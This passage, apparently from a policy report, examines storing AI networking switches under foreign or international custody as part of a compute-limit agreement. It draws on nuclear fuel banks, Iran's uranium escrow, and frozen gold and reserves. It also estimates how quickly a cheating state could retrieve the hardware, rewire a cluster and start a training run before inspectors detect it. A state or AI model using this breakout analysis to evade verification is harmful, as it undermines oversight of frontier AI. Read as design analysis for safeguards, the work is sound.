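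Kazakhstan also has reasons to stay on good terms with Moscow. Rosatom is to build a nuclear power plant there with help from a Russian export loan, and World Nuclear News' *Russia and Kazakhstan sign nuclear power plant agreement* gives a preliminary cost of $14.4 billion for its two units. That doesn't make Kazakhstan a bad host for reactor fuel, but the United States would be unlikely to store equipment that mattered to its rivalry with China in a country that borders both China and Russia. Switches could leave by air, but the aircraft would need permission to cross another country's airspace.

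### The Russian reserve at Angarsk

Russia keeps a similar reserve on different terms, with about 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at Angarsk in Siberia, which the IAEA valued at roughly $250 million in 2010. Russia owns the uranium, guards it and pays all the costs of keeping it. If the IAEA's Director General approves a request, Russia transfers the uranium to the agency, which passes it to the state that needs it. The buyer pays the market price, and the proceeds are used to refill the reserve.

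| Function | IAEA bank, Kazakhstan | Angarsk reserve, Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Title | IAEA | Russia, until it transfers uranium for a sale |
| Territory | Kazakhstan | Russia |
| Physical guard | Kazakh authorities and the Ulba plant | Russian authorities and the site's operator |
| Control of release | IAEA's Director General, under agreed criteria | IAEA's Director General, under agreed criteria |
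| Transport | The buyer takes over at the Ulba plant and ships through Russia or China | Russia delivers to St Petersburg, where the IAEA and then the buyer take over |

Angarsk was far quicker to set up. According to World Nuclear News' *Kazakhstan signs IAEA 'fuel bank' agreement*, the IAEA's board approved it in November 2009, and it was fully stocked and operating by December 2010. Russia already had the uranium, the site and the guards, and needed no host or transit state. If an AI agreement had to take effect within months, as the 120-day deadline in the draft by Scher and colleagues suggests, an arrangement like Angarsk's might be the only option at first.

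This arrangement is fast, but it leaves the IAEA with little assurance beyond Russia's word. Yudin's volume explains that Russia changed its legislation and guaranteed the export licences in advance. But until the handover the uranium is Russian property on Russian soil, so the immunities that protect the bank in Kazakhstan would not apply to it, and Russia could keep it by refusing to send it.

Refusal is a realistic worry because Russia is a major supplier. A state that Russia had cut off for political reasons could qualify for fuel from Angarsk, and the Director General would then be asking Russia to supply a customer it had just refused. Harvey discusses the same weakness in a British scheme, under which supplier governments promise not to block exports that the IAEA has certified. No court could punish a supplier that broke its promise, but the certificate would make the political motive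 hard to deny. That embarrassment might deter a government that relies on fuel sales and wants its customers to trust it.

By the definitions used here, Angarsk is international custody on the owner's territory, much like McGoldrick's proposal for Japan's plutonium. Russia might refuse to release its uranium, whereas an owner of networking switches might remove them without permission. A legal right to control release would not physically prevent either.

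### The limits of the analogy

The IAEA bought the uranium for the bank in Kazakhstan on the open market rather than taking deposits from countries, so no government can claim that it is only taking back its own property, as Iran could with its centrifuges. An AI custodian could get the same advantage by buying the networking gear, and for a few clusters the cost would be manageable. At the earlier estimate of $94 million for the lowest-layer switches of a 100,000-chip cluster, the bank's $150 million would buy the switches for about 160,000 chips. Switches for all 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's count would cost about $19 billion, not including the transceivers, the network cards or the upper layers. The former owners would probably also insist on a right to buy the gear back, which would bring back much of the original problem.

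Uranium is also interchangeable. A reactor operator can use any cylinder with the right enrichment, and the bank can replace whatever it sells. Rauf notes that the material does not deteriorate and can be stored safely for many years. Networking gear, by contrast, is designed to work with particular chips and software, and it loses value as newer generations appear. After five years a depositor might get back equipment that no longer suited its data centres. The depositor would also want its own devices back, with proof that nobody had tampered with them, because a rival with access to the store could have altered a switch to spy on the network or disable it. The IAEA can check a cylinder by weighing it and sampling the contents, but finding a hidden change in a switch is much harder.

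Most importantly, the bank exists to release its contents, and if it works badly, a reactor waits for fuel. The agreement is therefore designed for speed, with export exemptions, quick border procedures and cylinders kept ready for transport. A hardware store would need much the same terms for lawful retrieval, but it would also have to delay a depositor that wanted its hardware back too early, so its locks would have to keep out the owner as well as outsiders. The IAEA's locks and seals protect its uranium from outsiders, and nothing in the Kazakh agreement was written to slow down an owner's retrieval.

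The agreement has not had to withstand much pressure. Kazakhstan has no working power reactor that could use the fuel, and seizing it would damage the country's business as a large uranium exporter. Other governments would gain little by forcing Kazakhstan to seize the fuel, since Rauf puts the stock at three reactor reloads in a market that supplies more than 380 a year. The bank has received two deliveries of uranium but has never supplied any. A host that held a large share of America's or China's fast networking gear while an AI agreement was collapsing would face threats and offers that Kazakhstan has never faced.

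## What has happened when a third country held another state's property?

Kazakhstan stores uranium that belongs to the IAEA, but networking gear stored in a third country would normally still belong to the depositing state or its companies. Governments have kept nuclear material, gold, securities and, more recently, computer data in other countries. Returns make the news much less often than refusals, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the famous cases. Still, the refusals happened in France, Britain and Belgium, which shows that even countries with independent courts and long experience as custodians may refuse to return property.

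### A Turkish escrow for Iran's uranium

The closest thing to a model contract is the Tehran Declaration, which Iran, Turkey and Brazil signed on 17 May 2010 but which was never carried out. Iran would have deposited 1,200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium in Turkey and received in return 120 kilograms of fuel for a Tehran research reactor that makes medical isotopes. Crail (2010) notes in *Brazil, Turkey Broker Fuel Swap With Iran* that the deposit was about half of Iran's stock and, with further enrichment, roughly enough for one nuclear weapon.

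The idea of using a third country came from a dispute over who should go first. In October 2009 Iran agreed in principle to send the same amount to Russia for further enrichment, after which France would make the fuel. Iran then backed away and demanded "100 percent guarantees" that the fuel would arrive. It suggested exchanging everything simultaneously on Iranian soil, or in small batches. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, proposed that Turkey hold the uranium in escrow, keeping it until Iran received the fuel. President Obama endorsed the escrow in a letter to Brazil's president in April 2010.

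The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Declaration of the Ministers of Foreign Affairs* (2010) sets out the custody terms in a few sentences. The uranium would remain Iran's property while in Turkey, and Iran and the IAEA could both station observers there. Once the United States, Russia, France and the IAEA (the Vienna Group) committed to supplying the fuel, Iran would hand over the uranium within a month, and the group would deliver the fuel within a year. If the declaration's provisions were "not respected", Turkey would return the uranium "swiftly and unconditionally" at Iran's request.

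That last clause strongly favours the depositor. It doesn't specify who decides whether someone has broken the terms, but since Turkey had to comply unconditionally with Iran's request, Iran would in effect have decided. The declaration also sets no deadline or route for the return, and no penalty if Iran broke the terms. This was tolerable for a one-year swap in which Iran was giving up something valuable in advance. In an AI agreement, the same wording would let a depositor recover its hardware by alleging a breach.

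Turkey might have found it hard to keep even this promise to return the uranium unconditionally. A 2006 Security Council resolution already barred states from supplying Iran with enriched uranium, except in finished fuel for ordinary power reactors, and duties under the UN Charter override other agreements. Without an exemption, Turkey could have been forbidden to return the uranium. An AI custody agreement would have the same weakness if the host had to obey sanctions that others could impose later.

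The plan failed because the Vienna Group never accepted it. Western governments objected that Iran's stock had grown since October, from about 1,600 kilograms to between 2,000 and 2,400 by a French estimate. Removing 1,200 kilograms would have left Iran with about 400 in October but 800 to 1,200 in May, and the higher figure was enough for another weapon. Iran had also begun enriching uranium to 20%, which shortens the remaining work to weapons grade, and said it would continue even if the swap went ahead.

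The timing also hurt the deal, because the Security Council's five permanent members sent a draft sanctions resolution to the other members the day after the signing. Hillary Clinton, the US secretary of state, argued that Iran had agreed only to escape those sanctions. She said that buying time for Iran made the world more dangerous (quoted in Anthony 2010). Brazil and Turkey felt badly treated because they had obtained almost exactly what Obama's letter asked for. American officials replied that the letter had never been a complete statement of their position. The council adopted the sanctions on 9 June, with Brazil and Turkey voting against. Iran had indicated that it would not go through with the exchange under new sanctions, so the uranium stayed in Iran.

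The case shows the risk of fixing the quantity of a deposit while production continues, so a duty to store switches should cover every switch above a permitted number. Because the deposit never happened, the case provides no evidence about how Turkey would have behaved.

### The sale to Russia and the refusals of 2026

Five years later Iran did send uranium abroad, on different terms. On 28 December 2015 a ship left for Russia with more than 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium material, nearly all that Iran had. That year's nuclear deal let Iran keep 300 kilograms and required it to either dilute the rest or sell it abroad in exchange for natural uranium, and Iran chose the exchange.

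Iran sold this uranium to Russia, so there was no depositor, no release condition and nothing for Russia to return. When the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran could take its stored centrifuges out of a hall at Natanz, but it had no claim on the uranium in Russia. It had to enrich a new supply, which it could do because the deal had left it with several thousand working centrifuges. The sale therefore delayed Iran longer than escrow would have, but only until it had produced a replacement.

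A state could trade its fast switches for slower ones plus cash, much as Iran traded enriched uranium for natural uranium. That would avoid disputes over returning the equipment, but a state that wanted its switches back if its rival cheated would have less reason to join the agreement.

By late 2026 Iran was refusing to let any enriched uranium leave. The United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran again on 28 February. In June, while mediators were working on a peace deal, RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center* reported that Kazakhstan had come up as a possible third-party custodian. The memorandum that the American and Iranian presidents signed on 17 June instead made "down-blending on site" the minimum method for dealing with the stockpile, according to Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*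 (2026). Down-blending dilutes enriched uranium with less enriched material, so this minimum would have let the uranium stay in Iran, under IAEA supervision.

The memorandum gave the two sides 60 days to negotiate a final agreement. American strikes resumed within weeks, and on 8 July President Trump declared the memorandum over. Xinhua's *Why U.S. finds itself in stalemate as 60-day peace deadline expires* (2026) reported on 17 August that the 60 days had ended without a deal.

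Telyashev (2026), writing for the Russian state outlet Vesti, reported President Putin's statement on 1 October that Russia's offer to take some of the uranium was still open. Putin said everyone, including Israel and the United States, had originally agreed, but first Washington and then Tehran had hardened their positions. Later that month, Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, told a Pakistani mediator that the material was national wealth for use inside Iran, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells Pakistani mediator it rejects moving enriched uranium out of country* (2026). RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026) reported that Rezaei said in November that Iran would not remove "a single atom" and had informed Moscow. On the day those remarks came out, Sputnik's Chinese service (2026) carried a Russian foreign ministry statement that the offer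 stood and the decision was Tehran's.

Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that Iran still has not told the agency what happened to its highly enriched uranium after the 2025 strikes, so nobody outside Iran knows exactly what there is to move. In 2010 Iran was willing to give up half its enriched uranium in exchange for reactor fuel and a promise of return. Now, after two rounds of bombing, the uranium is one of the few things it has left to bargain with. Governments that want foreign custody for AI hardware would therefore do better to negotiate it before a confrontation, when handing the hardware over looks less like surrender.

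### Eurodif and Japan's plutonium

The background to Iran's 2009 demand for complete guarantees goes back to the mid-1970s, when the Shah's government bought an indirect 10% share in Eurodif, a company building a uranium enrichment plant at Tricastin in southern France. It also lent $1 billion towards construction. The share entitled Iran to a tenth of the plant's output.

After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government abandoned most of the Shah's nuclear programme and stopped paying. Eurodif went to court in Paris and had the loan frozen as security for its own claims. Iran argued that a foreign state's property was immune from such measures. In 1984 France's highest civil court ruled that courts could set aside this immunity when the property was part of the same commercial dealings as the claim. Iran later wanted enriched uranium as well as its money. The two governments settled in 1991,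 and France repaid about $1.6 billion in all, including interest, but delivered no uranium. Iran remained an indirect shareholder.

Iranian officials have cited Eurodif ever since as proof that foreigners will not honour nuclear supply contracts. The grievance is only partly fair, because Iran broke off its contracts first and eventually got its money back with interest. But it waited over a decade, and it never got the enriched uranium it had invested to obtain. Compensation paid ten years late would likewise not restore an AI hardware depositor's lost position in AI. The court's reasoning also suggests a risk for networking gear that belongs to a company such as Microsoft or Alibaba. The gear is plainly commercial property, so ordinary state immunity might not protect it from the company's creditors unless the custody agreement did.

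Japan has had a much better experience. It sent spent reactor fuel to France and Britain for reprocessing, and the separated plutonium remained Japanese. In 2014 about 35 tonnes of it were in Europe, and McGoldrick wrote that it must eventually go back to Japan. The amount had hardly changed by the end of 2023, when, according to Japan's government, about 21.7 tonnes were in Britain and 14.1 in France.

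France has returned some of Japan's plutonium several times. It sent about 250 kilograms by sea in 1984 and about 1.5 tonnes in 1992, on a freighter with an armed Japanese escort. These shipments needed US consent because much of the material came from American-supplied fuel. Later shipments were of finished reactor fuel, which is harder to misuse. No host country seems to have refused Japan's requests.

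Foreign plutonium has become stuck in Britain without any refusal to return it. In 2011 Britain decided to close the plant at Sellafield that was supposed to turn foreign customers' plutonium into fuel. Returning the plutonium as a powder would require exceptional security, and Japan has few reactors that can use it. The British government has offered to take ownership of foreign plutonium on suitable commercial terms. Stored switches could get stuck in a similar way if the vendor stopped supporting them or the host no longer had anyone qualified to test and pack them, even if they were still safe and still legally the depositor's.

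McGoldrick suggested extending the proposed IAEA custody to Japan's plutonium in Britain and France if both countries agreed. The terms would have been the same as in Japan, except that British or French authorities would have been responsible for the guards. McGoldrick thought Japan should place its domestic plutonium under IAEA custody even if Britain and France refused, presumably because new international control would need the consent of every government whose territory was involved.

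### Venezuela's gold in London

The Bank of England stores gold for other central banks, including about 31 tonnes for Venezuela. Venezuela's gold was worth about $1.9 billion in 2020, and the price of gold has more than doubled since.

In late 2018 Nicolás Maduro's government tried to withdraw some of Venezuela's gold from the Bank of England, which did not release it. In January 2019 Juan Guaidó, head of the National Assembly, claimed the presidency on the ground that Maduro's re-election had been a sham. Britain recognised Guaidó the following month. He appointed a rival board to run the central bank's foreign assets, and the two boards gave the Bank of England opposite instructions. In 2020 Maduro's board sued because it wanted to sell gold and pass the proceeds to a UN agency for use against the Covid pandemic.

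The UK Supreme Court ruled in December 2021 that British courts must accept their own government's decision about who is a foreign head of state. English courts therefore had to treat Guaidó as president, although Maduro controlled the country. They still had to decide whether to respect rulings by Venezuela's top court that had annulled Guaidó's appointments. The High Court declined to do so in 2022, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in 2023. By then the Venezuelan opposition had dissolved Guaidó's interim government and no longer had a president.

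In January 2026 American forces captured Maduro, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. Britain did not immediately recognise the new government, and early that year the Bank of England still held Venezuela's gold, more than seven years after Maduro's government first asked for it.

Nobody disputed that the gold belonged to Venezuela's central bank, but there was disagreement over who could speak for the bank, and a political decision by the host's government settled it. A custodian of AI hardware could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance to obey instructions from a particular office, or instructions signed with a particular set of cryptographic keys, whatever happened to the owner's government. This would protect the owner if the host found it convenient to recognize a different government, but it might also oblige the host to hand the hardware to whoever had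 seized power.

The long delay kept Venezuela from using the money during a severe economic crisis, but the gold gained value. Switches, by contrast, would be nearly worthless after seven years.

### Russia's reserves at Euroclear

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the European Union banned all transactions connected with the reserves of Russia's central bank. About €210 billion of these reserves were in the EU, including roughly €190 billion at Euroclear, a company in Brussels that holds securities for banks and governments and settles trades in them. As Russia's bonds matured, they turned into cash that Euroclear could not pay out.

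The legal basis is EU sanctions law. Russia still owns the reserves, which the EU describes as immobilised. But the EU considers that Euroclear's extra earnings from reinvesting the cash do not belong to Russia, and since 2024 it has directed most of the net profit to Ukraine. Those profits also help to repay a $50 billion loan from the G7 countries.

For more than three years, the EU's freeze on Russian reserves had to be renewed every six months by unanimous vote, so any member could have ended it. In December 2025 the EU used emergency economic powers, which require only a qualified majority, to keep the reserves frozen indefinitely. The same month, its leaders considered using the cash to fund a very large loan to Ukraine. Belgium objected that Russia might sue or retaliate, and that Belgium could be left to pay. The leaders decided to borrow €90 billion on the markets instead, but reserved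 the right to use the Russian assets later.

Russia's central bank responded by suing Euroclear in a Moscow court for 18.2 trillion roubles, about $230 billion. A Russian judgment is unlikely to be enforceable in Belgium, but Euroclear's clients have around €16 billion of assets in Russia that a court there could seize. A host that withholds another state's property can therefore expose its own companies to retaliation. This risk may discourage small hosts from storing a great power's hardware as well as from seizing it.

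The European case for the freeze is strong, since Russia had started a war and was using its wealth to fight it. But Russia had placed its reserves in a commercial system that had worked well for years, and the custody contract did not stop it from losing access within a week because of conduct unrelated to custody. In planning for the worst case, the United States or China would have to assume that a war, for example over Taiwan, could have the same effect on their stored AI hardware.

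### Servers under another state's protection

Estonia has tried to protect property it keeps in a foreign country from the host country. It keeps most of its official records only in digital form, and large cyberattacks in 2007 made it worry about losing them. In 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg to place copies of essential databases in a government data centre there, an arrangement known as a data embassy.

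The agreement borrows from the rules for diplomatic missions. Luxembourg's officials may not enter Estonia's part of the data centre without Estonia's permission. The equipment and data are immune from search, requisition and seizure, and Estonia controls who can use the systems. Luxembourg provides the building, the power and the outer security. Kazakhstan made similar promises to the IAEA, although the protected owner in that case is an international agency rather than another state.

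The terms of Estonia's agreement would suit stored networking gear reasonably well. They would stop a local court from attaching the equipment for a company's debts, as the Paris court attached Iran's loan. They would also prevent inspection by officials, including any who might be working with the depositor's rival. But an AI store would need an exception for the inspectors who check the seals. Like the uranium bank's terms, Estonia's agreement also does nothing to delay an owner who wants to withdraw its property, so a depositor with exclusive access to its own room could remove the equipment.

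Estonia's arrangement to keep copies of its data in Luxembourg has never faced a serious dispute. Both countries are members of the EU and NATO, and the copies have little value to anyone else. Estonia could also tolerate losing the copies because it has the originals, but a depositor that lost its switches could not restore them from a backup.

### Whose law applies in a foreign data centre?

A host's promise may not be enough if a company from another country runs the building. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) studied how often a foreign government could claim authority over a data centre through the company operating it. They collected public information on 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States.

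Two legal principles can apply at once. Under the territorial principle, a state has authority over what happens on its soil. Under the nationality principle, it also has authority over its own citizens and companies abroad. The United States and China have both passed laws requiring their companies to give the government data on request, wherever the data is stored. A data centre in Norway with an American operator may therefore be subject to both Norwegian and American law.

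American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the investment. Among projects with a reported AI use, American companies operated 27%, which accounted for 56% of the investment. Chinese companies operated 8% of all projects, which accounted for 5% of the investment. The researchers could confirm a domestic operator for 11% of the investment, so building a data centre at home often does not give a country sole legal authority over it.

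Richardson and colleagues then estimated the total American reach. They started from an industry figure that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States and added American operators' share of the remaining 46%, using investment as a stand-in for capacity. That gives 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48), or about 76%. The corresponding figure for AI data centres is 80%.

These numbers are rough. The data stops in the third quarter of 2024, before the largest recent AI projects, and includes plans that may never have gone ahead. China probably reports less than it builds, which would make 76% too high. But 36% of the investment had no identified operator, and some of that may be American. The researchers also stress that a legal claim is different from control, which depends on whether the company cooperates and whether the government can enforce its demands.

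A sealed warehouse needs no cloud provider, so a host could avoid the most obvious overlap by running the store itself. It would still have to vet its contractors. If an American firm supplied the alarms, guards or inventory software, Washington could order it to hand over information or stop work, and a Chinese depositor would know this. An American depositor would have the same concern about a Chinese contractor. Richardson and colleagues found only five countries where both American and Chinese companies operated data centres: Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia. Doing business with both sides might make a host more even-handed, but either side could then threaten that business to put pressure on the host.

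### Attacks on data centres in host states

Until 2026, the bombing of a commercial data centre in a third country was a largely theoretical risk. In the first days of the war that began on 28 February, drones directly struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud company, and another landed close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it, according to Amazon's messages to customers and reports by Reuters and other news organisations. The strikes caused structural damage and cut power, and water from the fire-suppression systems did further damage. Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions.

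The drones came during Iran's retaliation for the American and Israeli attack. The Arms Control Association says this retaliation included targets in Gulf states. The danger continued after the first ceasefire. Xinhua reports that in July, after new American strikes, Iran fired missiles and drones at American facilities in Bahrain, Kuwait, Qatar and Jordan.

Amazon's customers could copy their data and programs to another continent within hours or days, but stored hardware would have to stay in place during an attack. A host that is too small to threaten anyone may also be unable to defend a warehouse, and the Gulf states were in range of Iran's drones despite their wealth and American protection. An attacker might prefer destroying a rival's hardware in a third country to attacking the rival directly. Dividing the hardware among several hosts would limit the loss, but each site would need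 its own guards and inspectors.

### Which hosts gave property back?

The same custodian can return one depositor's property and withhold another's. In 2019, Poland's central bank collected 100 tonnes of gold from the Bank of England without difficulty while Maduro's central bank was trying to recover its own. France shipped plutonium to Japan in 1984, during its dispute with Iran over Eurodif. The vaults, courts and officials were much the same, so the difference must come mainly from the depositor's relations with the host.

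Poland and Japan were on good terms with their hosts and with the United States, and nobody disputed who governed them. Both hosts earned money and reputation from storing or processing other countries' property, and returning it did not help an enemy. When Iran, Venezuela and Russia lost access, their hosts were in serious political conflict with them or did not recognise their governments. In each case the host could also cite a respectable legal ground: unpaid commercial claims, the recognition of another president, or sanctions. A strong legal system therefore makes open theft unlikely, but it can also give the host lawful grounds to refuse access.

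A host country's formal neutrality may not protect the property it holds for another state. Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and later reported that more than 7 billion francs of the Russian central bank's assets were frozen there. It maintained that its neutrality concerned military support and did not prevent economic sanctions. A host of AI hardware might likewise stay legally neutral and still keep a depositor's switches.

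Special immunities might help, since the hosts that refused had not promised anything as specific as Luxembourg's agreement with Estonia. But Luxembourg has never had to choose between that promise and pressure from an ally, and neither did Turkey, whose promise to Iran would have been the hardest to keep. No host in these cases returned strategically important property to a state that the host's main ally was trying to restrain. A Chinese depositor would need a country friendly to the United States to do that, and an American depositor would need the same from a country friendly to China.

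## How long would it take to get the hardware back?

Even a willing host could not return a depositor's switches overnight. Retrieval time has five parts: the notice period, the decision to release, opening the store and checking its contents, transport, and installation, including cabling and testing. Nobody seems to have timed the whole process for networking gear. The nuclear cases give some idea of how long the early stages take, and the construction of large AI clusters gives some idea for installation. The rest can be estimated from equipment weight, flights and working hours.

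### What a lawful request has to go through

Under national custody, a lawful withdrawal is mostly waiting. The depositor announces what it wants to remove, waits out the notice period (14 days, if the agreement copied the rule Scher and colleagues propose for moving chips) and opens the store with inspectors watching. No outsider has to agree. A government that has decided to break the agreement can skip the notice and most of the inventory, cut the seals and load the trucks. Its engineers need to know which switch goes where, but the owner's records should tell them, and they don't have to wait while inspectors read serial numbers.

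Under international custody, someone must also decide whether to release the hardware, and how long that takes depends mainly on who decides. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council can act only by consensus. Any member of such a council could delay a request for release indefinitely by withholding agreement, without anyone formally refusing it.

The same draft contains two quicker procedures that negotiators could adapt. Under the first, training runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Two inspectors at a store could approve a release in the same way, perhaps within a day, although either could refuse. Under the second, the head of the technical body could change certain limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. A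 similar rule for stored hardware would let a depositor start collecting its switches as soon as a rival cheated, without first winning the rival's vote. But negotiators would need to decide what happens if the council hasn't approved the release after 30 days, since the switches might already be reinstalled.

If the international body's store is on the depositor's territory, this decision slows down only a depositor that asks for permission.

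Under third-country custody, a depositor that wants its hardware back lawfully has to satisfy whoever controls release. It also needs the host's help with things like export papers, an escort to the airport and permission to land. The depositor can skip the notice and the release decision only if the host helps it break the agreement or if it sends its own forces. If the host refuses and the depositor won't use force, the depositor does not get the hardware back and has to look for replacements.

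### The load for one large cluster

If a three-tier network of 64-port switches joined 65,536 chips, there would be 5,120 switches to move. Each switch in the lowest tier connects 32 chips and uses its other 32 ports to reach the tier above, so the lowest tier needs 2,048 switches. The middle tier needs another 2,048. The top tier needs only 1,024, because it has nothing above it and its switches can use all 64 ports to connect downwards. No tier is a bottleneck in this design, and 65,536 is the most chips that a three-tier network of this kind can join with 64-port switches.

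The design is close to current practice. Meta (2025) describes a three-tier network for its largest AI clusters, such as Prometheus, and its newest switches have 64 ports.

NVIDIA lists the weight of one such switch, the SN5600, as 23.5 kilograms, so 5,120 of them weigh about 120 tonnes. There are 65,536 links between the chips and the lowest tier, and the same number between each pair of adjacent tiers, for a total of 196,608. If every link is optical, with a transceiver at each end, the network has 393,216 transceivers. At an assumed 150 grams each, they weigh another 59 tonnes. Crates, padding and pallets might add 40%, also an assumption, which brings the load to about 250 tonnes. This total excludes the network cards, which stay in their servers, and the optical fibres, which stay in the building.

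A Boeing 747-8 Freighter can carry up to 133.9 tonnes, according to Boeing, so the load would fit on two flights. With the SN5610, a heavier version of the SN5600, the load would be about 275 tonnes and need a third flight. A lighter switch, described in NVIDIA's *QM97XX 1U NDR 400Gbps InfiniBand Switch Systems User Manual*, weighs 14.8 kilograms and puts two links through each transceiver. With that switch, the load would be about 155 tonnes, still slightly too much for one aircraft. Space is not a problem, because the 5,120 SN5600s take up only 142 cubic metres before packing, and Boeing's comparison with the previous model implies a hold of around 870 cubic metres.

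Distance adds days rather than weeks if the hardware can be flown. The longest journey, halfway round the world, is 20,000 kilometres, or about 22 hours in the air at 900 kilometres an hour. A single aircraft could deliver half the load, return for the rest and deliver it in less than a week, including refuelling and loading. Within the depositor's country, the same load would fill 13 trucks carrying 20 tonnes each and might arrive within a day or two. The journey would take weeks only if the hardware had to travel by land and sea, as the uranium bank's first delivery did.

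This calculation covers one cluster, but a large AI power would have many. The 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's count would make up 308 networks of this size, and their gear would need about 600 flights. A state that wanted all its gear back from abroad might wait a long time for aircraft. But one cluster could be enough to break a compute cap, and a government in a hurry would collect the gear for its best data centre first.

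### Putting the network back together

The best-documented fast installation is Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips that xAI built in Memphis in 2024. It is a good comparison for the worked example because its three-tier network uses the same switches, SN5600s. NVIDIA (2024), which supplied the equipment, reported that xAI built the facility and the cluster in 122 days, and that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived on the data center floor.

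The longer figure includes time spent on facilities that a depositor would already have. xAI started with a building, since it took over a disused industrial site (Data Center Frontier, *xAI's AI Factories*), but it still had to provide power and cooling for the chips. It is also unclear when the count began. Musk announced in early September that the work took 122 days "from start to finish" (Fortune, 2024), which implies a start around the beginning of May, but Fortune also reports that xAI selected the site only in June.

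The 19 days are more relevant because the building, power and cooling were presumably ready when the racks arrived. A depositor whose chips were still in place would have less to do than xAI, which was installing the servers as well as the network. But xAI's equipment was new, and much of it may have been assembled before delivery, since Data Center Frontier describes the rack as the project's standard building block. Crews refitting stored gear would have to do more by hand. NVIDIA's account is a press release meant to sell networking equipment, and the company doesn't say how many of the 100,000 chips were working when training began.

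A rough count of the labour gives a similar answer. Connecting the transceivers takes the most time. NVIDIA's manual for its *MMS4X00-NM-HGX 800Gbps Twin-port OSFP* transceiver (2026) attributes about 80% of transceiver problems to dirty connectors and instructs technicians to clean both the socket and the plug before joining them. Each transceiver takes two fibre cables, so the example network has 786,432 plugs to clean and insert. If a technician needs five minutes to seat one transceiver and connect both its cables, connecting them all takes 32,768 hours. Mounting, powering and configuring the switches adds 10,240 hours, at two hours per switch.

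That comes to 43,008 hours. A crew of 200 working ten-hour days would finish in about three weeks, and a crew of 500 in about nine days. Testing would then find faults. If one transceiver in a hundred took an hour to fix, 200 people could fix them all in two more days. They might not need to fix them all, because large clusters have constant failures anyway and a developer could begin training before every link worked. The times per item are guesses, and short links often use copper cables, which need no separate transceivers. A government that had planned a breach could also train its crews and label every cable beforehand.

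The work could take much longer if old switches failed, had lost vendor support or needed checking for tampering. A reasonable upper estimate is about two months. xAI took roughly 92 days to double Colossus to around 200,000 chips, but that included adding the chips themselves.

The agreement could lengthen this stage by requiring the fibres to be removed as well. The example network has 393,216 of them. If laying one takes 15 minutes, refitting them all would take 98,304 hours, or seven more weeks for a crew of 200. This delay doesn't depend on who holds the old cables, because a state could easily buy new fibre but would still have to lay it. Inspectors would need to make sure nobody laid a new set in advance. But a depositor with permission to restart its cluster would lose the same seven weeks.

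### Taking back only part of the store

A government may not need all its hardware back. The speed reached in real training, which is below the chips' peak, is the best measure of what part of a cluster can do. An H100's peak is 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic commonly used for training. At about 40% of that, or 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second per chip, 65,536 chips perform 2.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second and would finish a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 44 days. A quarter of the chips would take 177 days.

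| Chips connected | Switches | Packed load | 10<sup>24</sup> operations | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 5,120 | 250 tonnes | 11 hours | 4.4 days | 44 days |
| 16,384 | 1,280 | 63 tonnes | 1.8 days | 18 days | 177 days |
| 2,048 | 96 | 5 tonnes | 14 days | 141 days | 3.9 years |

These times are longer than the 12 days given earlier for 10<sup>26</sup> operations on 100,000 chips, mostly because the earlier figure was based on 8-bit arithmetic, which H100s perform twice as fast. Under the earlier assumptions, the full cluster would need 18 days for 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and a quarter of it would need 71 days. Newer chips would shorten the times further.

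The smallest network in the table needs only two tiers, so it uses fewer switches per chip, and its gear would fit on one truck. The middle network is about the size of a single large building, since Meta describes connecting 18,432 chips at that scale.

Whether it is worth retrieving only part of the hardware depends on the size of the run. Suppose a government seizes its hardware from a store at home. It needs three days to open the store and move the hardware, then 25 days to install all of it, so the full cluster starts on day 28. A quarter of the hardware could be ready around day 9. For a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the quarter finishes on about day 27, before the full cluster has started. For a run of 10<sup>26</sup>, the full cluster finishes on day 72 and the quarter on day 186. Both would finish on the same day for a run of around 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

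The government could also combine the two approaches by starting the larger run on the first quarter of the hardware and adding the other quarters as crews connected them. If the software allowed this, the run would finish about nine days earlier, on day 63. An inspector who arrived when a quarter of the hardware was missing would then be seeing the start of the larger run rather than a minor breach.

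A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations is still large enough to produce a leading model. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than this, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes Claude. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) points out that many of the models used considerably less, and that Anthropic has said the figure includes post-training, the later stage in which models learn by reinforcement. A model that needed half of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take 22 days to train on the full example cluster and 88 days on a quarter of it.

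backslashN thinks this is very bad news for agreements that rely on verifying computing power, because smaller clusters become dangerous. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov argues that it depends on how much computation the more dangerous capabilities require. Nesov reads Anthropic's statement as consistent with its largest models having used more than 10<sup>26</sup>, and uses 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> as a possible figure for one of them, Claude Fable 5.0. A run of that size would occupy the full cluster for 132 days, which is just within the four and a half months that Rahman's model treats as the practical limit. A quarter of the cluster would need almost a year and a half.

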